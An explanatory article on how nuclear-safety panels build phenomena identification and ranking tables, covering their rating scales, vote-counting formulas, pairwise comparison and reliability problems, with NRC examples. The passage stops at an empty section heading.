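# The Reliability of Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables as Expert Elicitation

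## What is a phenomena identification and ranking table, and what would make one reliable?

A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) is a list of the things that, in the opinion of a panel of experts, could affect the outcome of an accident. Each entry is rated on how strongly it affects the outcome and how well specialists understand it. The name also refers to the panel exercise that produces the table. Nuclear regulators and laboratories use PIRTs to decide which experiments to run and which computer models to improve, in a field where nobody can stage a real accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has sponsored many of these exercises and draws on them when it writes regulations and guidance, according to its *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*, a public description last updated in June 2024.

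The method arose in the late 1980s in the NRC's programme to quantify uncertainty in accident calculations. In September 1988 the agency began to allow realistic calculations of emergency cooling, provided that analysts stated the uncertainty. Ranking the phenomena was the third step of the procedure that supported the new rule, as Wilson and Boyack (1998) recount in *The role of the PIRT process in experiments, code development and code applications*. The method was soon used outside that procedure. Panels applied it to reactor fuel and to the casks that carry spent fuel, and Olivier and Nowlen (2008), in *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise*, applied it to fire modelling. For a planned gas-cooled reactor, Ball and Fisher (2008), in *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, reported on separate panels for accidents, fission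 products, high-temperature materials, graphite and hydrogen production. Three further NRC exercises between 2019 and 2024 covered newer fuel designs and fuel that stays in the reactor longer.

### The steps of the exercise

The NRC's *Burnup Credit PIRT Report* (2002) divides the exercise into nine steps, the first two of which are to define the issue and to state what the table is for. The report's sixteen-member panel considered spent fuel, which is usually less reactive than fresh fuel. The NRC had long approved transport casks on the assumption that the fuel inside was fresh, which was safe but made the casks needlessly conservative. The agency wanted to know what it would have to understand better before giving credit for the lost reactivity.

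The next step is to choose the hardware and scenario, because a phenomenon that dominates in one plant may hardly matter in another. The cask panel took a generic cask holding 32 fuel assemblies and assumed that an accident had broken the seals and let in water from a river or lake. The panel did not consider how the accident happened or how probable it was. Earlier panels had found that considering several designs or scenarios at once impedes the work, so a panel normally finishes one baseline table before asking how far it applies to others.

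A single accident may need more than one table. In *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)* (1989), Hanson, Wilson and colleagues studied a large pipe break in a production reactor, a type built to make nuclear materials. They separated the first two seconds or so from the later phase, when emergency cooling water arrives. On their scale of 1 to 9, pump performance received a 5 in the first phase and a 7 in the second.

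The fourth step is to choose the figure of merit, the outcome against which the panel judges importance. For the flooded cask, it was the neutron multiplication factor, which measures how close the fuel is to a self-sustaining chain reaction. For a control room fire, Olivier and Nowlen's panel used the time until the operators have to abandon the room. Smoke would matter a great deal to that figure of merit, but perhaps very little if the figure of merit were the strength of the ceiling.

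Choosing the figure of merit also requires judgment, and practical considerations affect the choice. Hanson and colleagues weighed four candidates for the first phase of the accident they studied. They chose the point at which significant steam voids form in the coolant, largely because the experiments needed to evaluate the uncertainty existed or soon would. They acknowledged that this criterion might be stricter than necessary, but rejected two less restrictive candidates, one of them the maximum surface temperature, because suitable data were unlikely to exist.

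Members then read the available experiments and analyses and list the phenomena. A phenomenon here can be a physical process, a material property, a test condition or anything else that helps to characterise the figure of merit. At this stage the members aim for a complete list, with a written definition of each entry so that they all rate the same thing.

The panel then rates each phenomenon's importance, usually as high, medium or low. On the NRC's 2007 panel for high-temperature materials, "high" meant a controlling impact on the figure of merit, "medium" a moderate one and "low" a minimal one. Each member of that panel first rated the phenomena individually. The members then discussed their reasons and agreed on a collective rating by consensus rather than by averaging, whereas larger panels tend to vote.

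The panel then gives each phenomenon a separate knowledge rating, on its own scale. The NRC added this step later because panel members in earlier exercises tended to call a phenomenon highly important when they did not understand it well. Finally, the panel records its definitions, ratings and reasons in enough detail for a knowledgeable outsider to follow them.

### Why "high importance, low knowledge" leads to research

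Suppose a panel considers a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which a reactor loses cooling water through a break. The panel's figure of merit is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. An invented table with four entries might look like this.

| Phenomenon | Importance | Knowledge | Reason recorded | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay heat, which the fuel gives off after shutdown | High | High | Drives the temperature rise; good measurements exist | Use existing models |
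| Heat flow across the gap between fuel and cladding | High | Low | Governs how fast heat leaves the fuel; gap size during the accident is uncertain | Commission research |
| Heat stored in the vessel wall | Low | High | Small beside the heat from the fuel | None |
| Gas dissolved in the cooling water | Low | Low | Few data, but little effect expected | None, unless the importance rating changes |

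Only the second entry calls for research. Decay heat matters at least as much, but modellers can already calculate it well enough that new experiments would add little. The NRC's 2001 panel on LOCAs with high-burnup fuel, meaning fuel that has yielded a lot of energy per tonne, judged decay heat to be important and known well enough to model.

The reasoning follows a standard approximation from error analysis. If a result *y* depends on an input *x*, then the uncertainty that *x* contributes to *y* is roughly

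Δ*y* ≈ |∂*y*/∂*x*| × Δ*x*,

that is, the sensitivity of the result to the input multiplied by the uncertainty of the input. The importance rating is a rough stand-in for the sensitivity, and the knowledge rating for the uncertainty. To put invented numbers on it, let an error of 1% in decay heat shift the calculated peak temperature by 10 °C, and let the decay heat be uncertain by 2%. It then contributes about 20 °C. If an error of 1% in gap heat flow shifts the temperature by only 4 °C, but the value is uncertain by 30%, the contribution is 120 °C. The gap is the better place to spend money.

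This also explains why it does harm when experts rate a phenomenon "high" because it is poorly understood, a habit the NRC noticed in early panels. These experts let uncertainty raise a rating that should reflect only sensitivity. Once the panel adds a knowledge rating, the same uncertainty counts twice, and a minor but obscure phenomenon can end up at the top of the research list. A separate knowledge scale discourages this habit but cannot prevent it.

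The 2007 materials report cautions that picking out the entries with high importance and low knowledge may fail to capture the true uncertainty. This could happen if, for example, a phenomenon of medium importance shifts the temperature by 2 °C for each 1% of error and is uncertain by 80%. It would contribute 160 °C, more than the gap does, but a shortlist confined to "high" ratings would leave it out. Phenomena also interact, and a table with one row per phenomenon represents those interactions poorly.

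Still, some screening is unavoidable. Hanson and colleagues argued that it would not be cost-effective to examine every parameter and model in a large accident code equally closely. They wanted later analysis to concentrate on the phenomena ranked 5 or higher, which made up about 27% of the plausible phenomena in their tables.

When an entry reaches the research list, the sponsor has to choose a kind of test. An integral test reproduces many interacting phenomena of an accident, such as by taking a fuelled rod through the temperature history of a LOCA. A separate-effect test isolates one phenomenon or a few, such as the rate at which a piece of cladding oxidises in steam. The 2001 fuel panel thought that a research programme needed both. Integral tests come closest to the real accident but are too expensive for any programme to rely on alone, while separate-effect tests let researchers study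 particular parameters in detail. Researchers then have to use calculations to apply the results from the test rig to the power plant.

A separate-effect test may show exactly how a phenomenon behaves without showing whether it matters in the accident. An integral test gives more direct evidence for ranking the phenomenon's importance, and it can reveal phenomena that nobody listed. The 2001 panel recommended high-burnup rods for the integral tests partly to help researchers discover phenomena not yet recognised.

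### Agreement and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel judgments of the same question agree, while validity is the degree to which a judgment matches later evidence. A PIRT can be reliable in several ways. The members of a panel may agree with one another, two panels given the same plant, scenario and figure of merit may reach the same ratings, or one panel may give the same ratings again a few years later. A changed rating is not a fault if new data have become available in the meantime.

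Agreement within a panel is the easiest of these to observe but probably the weakest as evidence, because the procedure itself produces some of the agreement. The members have read the same database and seen the same presentations, and small panels usually talk until they settle on a single rating.

A comparison between panels is more demanding. Hanson and colleagues had three panels rank the same pipe break with only limited contact between them. Two panels gave ranks of 8 and 9 to flashing in the fuel assembly, the sudden boiling of water when the pressure falls. The third gave it a 3 because its members thought the effect unlikely in the first phase of the accident. The final table lists flashing at 9. The dissenting panel had accepted a high rank pending confirmation, and in the few cases where discussion produced no consensus, the rule was to keep the highest rank proposed. The final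 table doesn't show that the panels had started six points apart on a nine-point scale.

Disagreement on that scale counts against validity, because flashing cannot be of both low and high importance to the same outcome. Agreement is much weaker evidence in favour of validity, as a hypothetical example based on the history of reactor fuel shows. In the 1970s, the data on fuel behaviour extended to a burnup of about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne. Specialists believed that they could extrapolate somewhat beyond this, and the NRC eventually permitted burnups of up to 62. Suppose the agency had convened six fuel experts in 1978 and asked them to rate the importance of faster cladding corrosion at high burnup in a LOCA. All six know the same data, which show no such effect, and all six vote "low". A second panel votes the same way, as does the first panel when it meets again in 1980.

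By the mid-1980s, measurements at higher burnups had shown unexpected changes in the structure of the fuel pellets and faster cladding corrosion. The NRC concluded in its 2001 report that extrapolating from the low-burnup data was no longer appropriate. The imaginary experts would have agreed perfectly within the panel, between panels and over time, but they would all have been wrong, because they had learned from the same incomplete evidence.

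Members of a panel can also share an error because of other work they are doing. One of the three panels in the 1989 study consisted of senior analysts at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. It gave a 9 to the pressure distribution in the chamber that feeds water to the fuel, while the other two panels gave it a 5 and a 6. On reconsideration, the Idaho analysts decided that problems with a computer code in another task they had at the time had unduly influenced them, and they came to agree with the other panels. A poll of the Idaho panel alone might well have missed the error.

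### Ratings compared with probabilities

The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) classes the PIRT as a special type of expert elicitation whose outcomes are typically not defined in advance. In the more familiar type, experts give probabilities, or a range of values with probabilities attached. Under the guidance, the purpose of any elicitation is to represent the spread of views in the technical community, not to create new knowledge. This is a modest aim, which the imaginary panel of 1978 would have fully met.

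The two types differ most in how people can use the answers afterwards. In an elicitation published in 2008, the NRC asked experts how often pipes and other passive components would fail in a way that caused a LOCA. The results gave a mean, a median, and 5th and 95th percentiles for six break sizes and three time periods. In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) checked these figures against two decades of further evidence. A newer model of how cracks grow in pipes gave frequencies within or below the range of the original base cases. Operating records from 2005 to mid-2024 suggested frequencies at least ten times lower for the three largest break sizes, which Sallaberry and colleagues attributed to measures such as better materials, changed water chemistry and more inspections.

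The second comparison is not fully independent, because it multiplies the rate of lesser pipe failures by the chance that such a failure becomes a LOCA, which comes from the original experts' own answers. Even so, the experts had given numbers that later evidence could have shown to be far too low.

A "high" rating is not a numerical prediction. Suppose an experiment finds that gap heat flow can shift the peak cladding temperature by 60 °C. A panellist who voted "high" may call this a controlling impact, one who voted "medium" may call it moderate, and the materials panel's definitions would not settle the argument. It is also impossible to check the panellists' calibration (how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right) when they have stated no confidence. A panel could avoid much of the difficulty by agreeing on a threshold beforehand, for example that "high" means a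 shift of more than 100 °C when the phenomenon varies over its plausible range. Otherwise, whoever judges the ranking later has to choose the threshold after seeing the results.

The order of the ratings is easier to check. Phenomena that a panel rated "high" should affect the figure of merit more than those it rated "low". A sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a model's output changes when its inputs vary, can test this without an agreed threshold. But the result is only as accurate as the model, which is least likely to be right about phenomena with low knowledge ratings.

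## How does a panel turn its members' opinions into importance ratings?

The table usually has room for only one entry per phenomenon, so a panel has to combine its members' opinions. Panels have done this by discussing until they agree, by counting votes, and by comparing phenomena in pairs and calculating weights from the answers. The choice of method affects which phenomena reach the research list and how much of the panel's disagreement a reader can find in the published table.

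### Discussion to a single rank

Early panels typically had six to eight members and recorded one rank for each phenomenon, with the option of noting a member's exception.

Discussion makes panel members defend their reasons and can expose a bad one, as it did in 1989 for the Idaho analysts whose rating had relied too heavily on another project. But a "high" that eight members reached independently looks the same in the table as a "high" that six members talked the other two into. Private ratings made before the discussion, as on the 2007 materials panel, show where members started, if the panel publishes them. When members still disagree after discussion, the 1989 rule of keeping the highest proposed rank guards against overlooking a phenomenon but makes the research list longer.

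### Counting votes

The panel behind the NRC's *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2001) had 22 members, too many to settle on a single rank for each phenomenon through debate. They came from reactor vendors, utilities, universities, consultancies and foreign laboratories, and four of them worked for Westinghouse. They split into two working groups, one for analysis and one for experiments. A rating of "high" meant that a phenomenon had a dominant impact on the figure of merit, which was fragmentation of the cladding.

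No one on the large panel was an expert in everything, so members voted only where they had a firm opinion, generally from direct experience. As a result, each phenomenon received far fewer votes than the panel had members. Most received four to seven votes on importance, and none received more than about nine.

To condense the counts, the panel devised two scores. If *H*, *M* and *L* are the numbers of high, medium and low votes, then

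importance ratio = 100 × (*H* + *M*/2) / (*H* + *M* + *L*).

Likewise, if *K*, *PK* and *UK* are the numbers of votes for "known", "partially known" and "unknown", then

knowledge ratio = 100 × (*K* + *PK*/2) / (*K* + *PK* + *UK*).

In a quench test, for example, researchers heat a piece of cladding and then cool it suddenly with water to see whether it breaks. One entry for this test was the temperature of the cladding when the water arrives. On importance, five members voted "high" and one "medium", which gives 100 × 5.5/6, or 92. On knowledge, three voted "known" and four "partially known", which gives 100 × 5/7, or 71. The panel shortlisted phenomena with an importance ratio above 75 and a knowledge ratio below 75, so this one qualified. The panel called both cut-offs arbitrary but thought they conveyed its views adequately, and it advised users to also look at phenomena that narrowly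 missed them.

A little algebra shows how strict the importance cut-off is. The ratio exceeds 75 only if

*H* > *M* + 3*L*.

The high votes must therefore outnumber the medium votes plus three times the low votes. One low vote cancels three high votes, so it can decide the result when five people vote, though it might not matter much when 22 do.

### One low vote on alloy type

Fuel cladding is mostly zirconium, with about 1% tin or niobium for strength. Newer alloys such as ZIRLO and M5 were then coming into use alongside the older Zircaloy, and the panel had to judge whether the choice of alloy mattered in each kind of separate-effect test. For quench tests, two members voted "high", two "medium" and one "low". Counting each "high" as 1, each "medium" as ½ and each "low" as 0 gives a total of 3 from five votes, so the importance ratio was 100 × 3/5, or 60.

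The NRC's *Implications From the Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* (2001) attributed this score to the single low vote. The voter cited existing data that showed no significant effect of alloy type on quench results. NRC staff thought the rating was probably too low, because researchers had run very few quench tests on high-burnup fuel and could not readily assess how the axial constraints on the rod affected the outcome. Alloy type had scored above 75 for four of the panel's six kinds of test. The staff concluded that researchers should test all the significantly different alloys.

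The two medium votes, as well as the low one, kept alloy type off the shortlist. If the member who voted low had abstained, the ratio would have been exactly 75, and the test requires more than 75. A medium vote from that member would have made it 70. Only a high vote would have been enough, raising the ratio to 80.

Burnup in the same quench tests received two high votes and two medium votes. The formula counts "medium" as half of "high", so burnup scored exactly 75 and missed the shortlist, which required a score above 75. If "medium" had counted as 0.51, burnup would have passed. The voters chose words, not numbers, so their votes don't establish that a moderate influence is worth exactly half of a dominant one.

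More than ten phenomena in the separate-effect tables met one criterion but missed the other because they scored exactly 75, a score that four voters can easily produce. The panel also applied these criteria inconsistently. Its written analysis lists the test temperature for low-temperature mechanical tests as meeting both, even though the importance ratio was exactly 75. It also lists the location of a cladding burst, even though the knowledge ratio was 83.

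### Different votes with the same score

The following entries from the 2001 tables show how much information disappears when a panel reduces its votes to one number.

| Phenomenon | High | Medium | Low | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution across the fuel pellet, in fuel rod analysis | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Cracking, in fuel relocation tests | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| Burnup, in quench tests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 75 |
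| Test temperature, in low-temperature mechanical tests | 3 | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| Whether the rod contains fuel, in integral tests | 7 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Crystal structure of the cladding after cooling, in phase tests | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

All five voters on the pellet's power distribution rated its influence as moderate. On cracking, two voters rated the effect as dominant and two as small, so either at least two of them were wrong or the two pairs were answering different questions. A research planner has little reason to revisit the power distribution, but cracking needs more discussion or perhaps an experiment. Because the two phenomena have the same importance ratio, a planner who sorts the list by that ratio will treat them alike. Printing an agreement statistic beside the ratio would distinguish them.

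The last two rows show the effect of abstention. Two votes out of a possible 22 were enough to give the crystal structure a perfect score and put it on the shortlist. The other members may have agreed, disagreed or had no idea. Abstention keeps uninformed guesses out of the score, but the people with firm opinions about a phenomenon may be mostly those who study it, and they have some incentive to think it matters. The tables give counts without names, so a reader cannot check this or see how many votes came from one employer.

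A panel can agree almost unanimously on a high rating without estimating how much the item affects the result. Burnup received five high votes and one medium vote as a criterion for choosing rods for the integral tests. The voters reasoned that a programme about the safety of high-burnup fuel had to use high-burnup fuel. They had not identified any specific mechanism by which burnup would change the result. Their reasoning is sensible guidance for an experimenter, but an importance rating should estimate how sensitive the result is to burnup.

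### What the panel learned about its own procedure

The NRC's panel ended its work with twelve "procedural insights", several of them about preparation. Members need a common understanding of what counts as a reason for a rating before they start to rank, in addition to the usual written definitions. They also benefit when specialists present the data and computer results and explain the limits of the code. The list should suit the people who will use it, which is why this panel included test conditions among its phenomena. The panel also found that a figure of merit works best when it is physically close to the phenomena. It therefore chose cladding fragmentation over the loss of a coolable core, although fragmentation was the more conservative choice.

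The panel found written ballots less effective than votes taken in a meeting, because people who vote by ballot do not hear one another's arguments. It took most of its votes in meetings. One drawback the panel did not list is that votes that follow a shared discussion are not independent. This may help to explain why all seven voters gave the same rating to 15 of the 18 initial conditions in the plant analysis. A panel could get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by collecting private votes, discussing them and then voting again.

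The panel acknowledged that members sometimes gave contradictory reasons for their ratings and that there was no time to explore the differences immediately. It went back to them only for phenomena that had become candidates for significant spending. This saved time, but it left wrong "low" ratings mostly unexamined, even when members had given conflicting reasons for them, because a phenomenon rated "low" would not become a candidate for spending. Members also gave many of their reasons aloud while the facilitator was pressing to finish the agenda, and these were difficult to extract from the transcript. The panel strongly recommended smaller working groups for any future exercise of this size.

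Two of the insights concern the meaning of a rating. Phenomena often cause one another, but the panel chose to rate them singly rather than as linked chains. It also noticed that when members knew a process was highly unlikely, this seemed to have influenced their importance votes. A "low" might therefore mean that a process has little effect when it happens, or that it has a large effect but rarely happens. The panel wanted future exercises to include explicit questions about frequency.

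### A ranking that the discussion overtook

Before rating phenomena for the separate-effect tests, the experimental group listed and ranked the tests that might be useful. High-temperature oxidation came first, quench tests second, studies of the metal's phases third and mechanical properties fourth. Tests of the rod's response to an earthquake and of fuel relocation came last.

During the later discussion, one expert reviewed the history of the NRC's limits on cladding damage, a peak temperature of 1204 °C and oxidation of 17% of the wall thickness. According to this account, the limits came from the work of a researcher named Hobson, who compressed rings of oxidised and quenched cladding to see whether they were still ductile. Integral tests served only as confirmation. The regulators did not want to rely on them alone because they could not be sure that the apparatus held a rod as a real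 fuel assembly would.

The group responded by adding ductility tests after quenching to its list under mechanical properties, which already ranked fourth, but it never re-ranked the whole list. The tests that had produced the existing safety limits therefore ranked below the quench tests. The NRC's staff judged this order wrong and blamed the way the discussion had evolved. The procedure allows a panel to revisit any step, but someone has to notice that a new argument has undermined an earlier vote.

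The discussion had more effect than the ranking table, which gave readers little reason to expect what the agency then did. The agency added ductility tests to its programme at Argonne National Laboratory, including ring-compression tests like Hobson's at 135 °C. It also considered making ductility tests the main basis for assessing the limits and using the integral test as confirmation, as regulators had done originally.

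### Who may draw the conclusions

Besides its size, the 2001 group faced a legal obstacle to a common verdict. It was not a Federal Advisory Committee, the legal form under which outside groups give collective advice to US agencies, so it could not offer the NRC a consensus on any issue or advice as a group. The members could only record their individual votes and reasons.

NRC staff, rather than the panel, drew the conclusions, using the rankings, the recorded reasons, the meeting transcripts and their own notes. The NRC cautioned that these conclusions did not necessarily represent the views of any expert or of the group. The staff's corrections on alloy type and ductility tests seem well argued, but the NRC sponsored the panel, was already running a research programme on these accidents, and had expected the panel to confirm that programme. The panel never endorsed an overall interpretation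 of its votes and reasons, so readers who want to know what the experts thought have to consult those directly.

### Comparing phenomena in pairs

A vote for "high" depends on where each member draws the line between high and medium. Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP) avoids the need for that line by having members judge which of two items matters more, and by how much. In *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems*, Dimenna and Larson (1990) applied AHP to an accident in which a reactor's steam generators lose their supply of water.

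| | Price | Comfort | Service | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Comfort | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Service | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.15 |

Each number gives the importance of the item on the left relative to the item at the top. The buyer makes only three judgments: price counts four times as much as comfort and three times as much as service, and comfort counts twice as much as service. The remaining entries are ones or reciprocals of these three numbers.

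With three items, the weights follow from multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root:

- Price: ∛(1 × 4 × 3) = 2.29
- Comfort: ∛(1/4 × 1 × 2) = 0.79
- Service: ∛(1/3 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.55

These add up to 3.63, and dividing each by that total gives the weights in the table. These weights match the matrix's principal eigenvector, which the method uses to define weights in general.

The judgments don't quite fit together. If price counts four times as much as comfort, and comfort twice as much as service, then price should count eight times as much as service, but the buyer said three. To measure the mismatch, multiply the first row by the weights:

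1 × 0.630 + 4 × 0.218 + 3 × 0.151 ≈ 1.96.

This is about 3.108 times the weight of price, and the other rows give the same factor. With perfectly consistent judgments, the factor would be 3, the number of items. The consistency index is the excess over 3 divided by one less than the number of items, or 0.108/2 = 0.054. Saaty divided this index by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which he put at 0.58 for three items. The resulting consistency ratio is 0.054/0.58, or about 0.09, so the buyer's judgments fall just within the customary limit of 0.10.

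However, whether the buyer passes depends on the numbers assigned to the words. Dimenna and Larson introduced these entries as values on Saaty's usual scale of 1 to 9, but the entries reproduce the results the paper gives for a shorter scale of 1 to 5. On the shorter scale, 4 means "demonstrated importance", 3 means strong importance and 2 means weak importance. On the longer scale, the same words become 7, 5 and 3. The weights would then be 0.74, 0.17 and 0.09, and the consistency ratio would rise to 0.20, twice the limit, so the buyer would fail.

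The scale can change the ranking as well. To score a car, Dimenna and Larson multiplied its weight on each criterion by the weight of that criterion and added the results. Car A came first on both scales, with 0.53 on the longer one and 0.43 on the shorter. Car C ranked just above car B on the longer scale (0.24 to 0.23) and just below it on the shorter (0.28 to 0.29). Dimenna and Larson didn't expect such reversals to matter much in larger problems. They also thought that the method did not justify distinctions between closely ranked items.

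Passing the consistency check is not evidence that an expert's comparisons are correct. An expert who considers all the phenomena equally important and enters 1 for every comparison gets a perfect result. The weights also show only relative importance, because they always add up to 1, so three trivial phenomena can receive the same weights as three dominant ones. If a panel instead votes "low" on all three, its ratings show that the phenomena are unimportant, which pairwise weights cannot show.

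The number of judgments also grows quickly, because comparing *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. The 18 initial conditions in the 2001 plant analysis alone would have needed 153. Analysts keep the number down by arranging the problem as a hierarchy. In the reactor example, they compared parts of the plant, such as the core and the steam generator, and then the phenomena within each part. But Dimenna and Larson warned that the hierarchy affects the final ranks and that there is no prescribed method for choosing it.

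A panel that uses pairwise comparison must still combine its members' judgments. Dimenna and Larson suggested that the group could agree on one matrix, which brings back the difficulties of consensus. Otherwise, an analyst can merge the members' individual judgments, or calculate each member's weights and merge those. In an experiment with a seven-member panel, *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) found that both ways of merging led to the same collective ranking, as did a simple majority rule for each pair. This was one small experiment, and the result might not hold for a panel with sharper disagreements.

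### The low-power shutdown exercise

A later NRC exercise combined pairwise comparison with private interviews and a group meeting. The agency was building a detailed risk model of a nuclear plant and needed to know which shutdown and low-power conditions to include. Analysts had identified twenty plant operating states, which differed in pressure, temperature and equipment in service. Fires, floods, earthquakes and internal failures could occur in any of them, and modelling every combination was impractical. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise* (2020) set out to rank the combinations by their importance to two outcomes, core damage and a release of radioactive material from a damaged core.

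Seven experts met several times to learn the method and settle the criteria, and then each filled in the forms in an individual session. They compared the criteria with one another, did the same for the sub-criteria, and then rated each operating state. Rating the states saved a great deal of work, since comparing twenty states in pairs would take 190 judgments for every criterion. The organisers reviewed the individual results before the group met again. Peer reviewers followed the process, and the experts assessed their own level of knowledge.

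The NRC published each expert's priorities as well as the combined ones, so readers can see whether a middling combined priority reflects seven similar judgments or a split between high and low ones, and which experts were on each side. The priorities depend on the chosen criteria and the numbers used in the comparisons, and the NRC cautioned that they apply specifically to the plant in the study.

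## How are knowledge ratings assigned?

An important phenomenon reaches the research list only if the panel also judges that specialists know too little about it. Panels have defined this knowledge rating in different ways. The 2001 panel on high-burnup fuel used percentages, while the fire-modelling panel rated models and data on separate scales. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRT) for Fukushima-daiichi Accident* describes how, after the March 2011 accident, a Japanese national project ranked phenomena to decide which ones its computer codes should model better. The project wanted to estimate where the molten fuel had gone, because radiation made it hard to take measurements inside the reactors. A more recent panel considered fuel dispersal, the escape of fuel fragments from a burst rod. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation,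 Dispersal* (Palazov, Bolger and colleagues, 2024) assessed both the level of knowledge and the associated uncertainty.

| Exercise | What the panel rated | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| High-burnup fuel (2001) | Knowledge and understanding of the phenomenon | Known: about 75–100% of full knowledge. Partially known: about 25–75%. Unknown: 0–25% |
| Next Generation Nuclear Plant (2007–2008) | The current knowledge base | High, medium, low |
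| Fire modelling (2008) | Adequacy of available models | High: at least one mature model should represent the phenomenon over the full range of conditions. Medium: a candidate model covers part of the range. Low: no significant exploratory work, and the form of a model is unknown or speculative. Uncertain: the panel does not know the state of the models |
| | Adequacy of existing data | High: a detailed database exists, or existing knowledge allows a highly reliable assessment. Medium: the data are moderately detailed, old or of doubtful quality. Low: there is no database, or only a crude one |
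| | Feasibility of getting new data | High: existing experimental capabilities are enough. Medium: they need moderate extension. Low: they need significant development |
| Fukushima | State of knowledge | Known, partially known, unknown |
| Fuel dispersal (2024) | Level of knowledge and related uncertainty | Levels such as "low", with uncertainty assessed as well |

The middle knowledge rating had different consequences in different exercises, although the labels look similar. For the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a phenomenon of high importance counted among the most significant if knowledge was low or medium, according to Ball and Fisher. In the fire exercise, only low knowledge put such a phenomenon in the top group. On the 2001 panel, a phenomenon that every voter called "partially known" had a knowledge ratio of 50, well below the cut-off of 75. The Fukushima project summarised knowledge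 of each phenomenon by its maximum score over four phases of the accident, which hides any difference between the phases.

### What a low rating can mean

The 2001 percentages have a clear meaning only if someone knows what full knowledge would include. An expert in the 1970s could have claimed 90% for cladding corrosion after counting all the processes then known, and would have missed the faster corrosion at high burnup. The boundaries also have a large effect on the score. If all the voters put specialists' knowledge at 76%, they vote "known" and the knowledge ratio is 100, but if they all put it at 74%, they vote "partially known" and the ratio is 50. The notes to the table on separate-effect tests end "partially known" at 70%, which leaves a gap before "known" begins.

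The NRC's panel acknowledged that it had sometimes rated how well specialists knew a parameter and sometimes how well they knew its effect on the accident. The two ratings can differ widely. For example, a laboratory can measure the niobium content of cladding accurately without knowing what the niobium does when cold water hits the hot metal. The panel recorded which of the two it had rated for each group of phenomena, but the knowledge ratio is calculated the same way for both.

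Even when panelists are asked a clear question about the effect, their rating doesn't show why knowledge is poor. The 2001 panel listed film boiling, in which a layer of steam separates the hot rod from the water, as a candidate for further work because fundamental models did not exist and the data were widely scattered. It thought both problems were worse for the spacer grids, which hold the rods apart and affect how the rods cool. A single rating covers both the missing models and the scattered data, although a sponsor might have to pay different people to fix them.

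The fire panel's findings show that the deficiencies can occur separately. For smoke and toxic gases from burning cables, panellists thought that correlations proven on other materials might well apply, but they lacked the cable data to check. Researchers could readily do experiments on sprinklers whose spray hits pipes and other obstructions, but the panel expected great difficulty in building a model that would predict the results. For fires in electrical cabinets, the panel had no adequate model of how the earliest stage of combustion turns into open flame, which suggests a gap in understanding of the physics itself.

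The panel also gave low ratings on a subject outside its field. Risk analysts use records of past fires to estimate the probability that a fire is still burning after a given time. The panel found this method questionable and rated its adequacy as low to medium. But specialists in human reliability usually handle such questions, and Olivier and Nowlen pointed out that fire models for nuclear plants had not traditionally covered human behaviour. The rating is therefore better evidence of the limits of fire models than of how much is known about fire brigades.

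On one of the Next Generation Nuclear Plant panels, members could leave out whole tables. Two members from Oak Ridge National Laboratory submitted joint tables for normal operation and for reactivity accidents, but none for the other six event classes. Ball and Fisher listed the individual tables by the members' initials and marked the missing ones as intentionally omitted. This label at least keeps readers from mistaking one member's omission for a low state of knowledge in the whole field.

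### What the fire panel's extra ratings add

Olivier and Nowlen's seven panellists assigned up to five knowledge ratings to each phenomenon. They rated the available models, the existing data for running a model and the existing data for testing it. If they rated either kind of data below "high", they also rated how feasible it would be to obtain more.

The separate rating for models is easier to dispute than a percentage of full knowledge. "High" requires at least one mature model, so a critic can ask which model the panel had in mind and what conditions it covers. However, the panellists considered only models that NRC staff and plant operators could readily get, including those with a licence fee but not proprietary models that were not generally available. "Low" could therefore mean that a good model existed but its owner kept it private. The scale also has no rating for a phenomenon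 that researchers have studied for years without finding a promising model, because "medium" requires a candidate model and "low" requires that no significant exploratory work has taken place.

The data ratings help a sponsor decide whether to pay for experiments or for better use of existing results. But under the definition of "high", existing knowledge that allows a highly reliable assessment can substitute for a detailed database, so a confident panel could give the top rating without any database.

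The feasibility rating was supposed to identify the "low hanging fruit". Sponsors can also use it to see which experiments may fail. But the organisers used only importance and state of knowledge to sort the phenomena into four priority levels. An easy experiment and a nearly impossible one could both end up in Level 1, the group with high importance and low knowledge, so sponsors still had to consult the feasibility ratings.

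Panellists could also answer "uncertain" on importance. This meant that the phenomenon might be important and that someone should explore it through a sensitivity study or experiments, then revise the table. Without this option, a panellist who cannot tell must either abstain, and be left out of the count, or make a guess that looks like an informed vote. In the control room scenario, for example, panellists did not know whether the false ceiling, an open plastic grate, was likely to hold back the rising smoke and force the operators out early.

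On the scale for models, "uncertain" meant instead that the panel did not know what models existed. Asking the right specialist might settle that, whereas uncertain importance may take an experiment to resolve. The organisers put both into Level 3. Level 2 contained phenomena with high importance and medium knowledge, or medium importance and low knowledge. A phenomenon that might dominate the outcome could therefore rank below one that the panel considered of only medium importance. The main text of the report discussed only Level 1, so the panel's doubts were recorded but received little priority.

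Panellists also rated feasibility as "uncertain", although the published scale did not include that rating. For fires in a switchgear room, they used it for the feasibility of getting new data on manual firefighting, because the subject lay outside their expertise. For the control room fire, they rated the feasibility of getting such data as low, which looks like a more informed answer even though their expertise was the same.

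### How smoke detection received its rating

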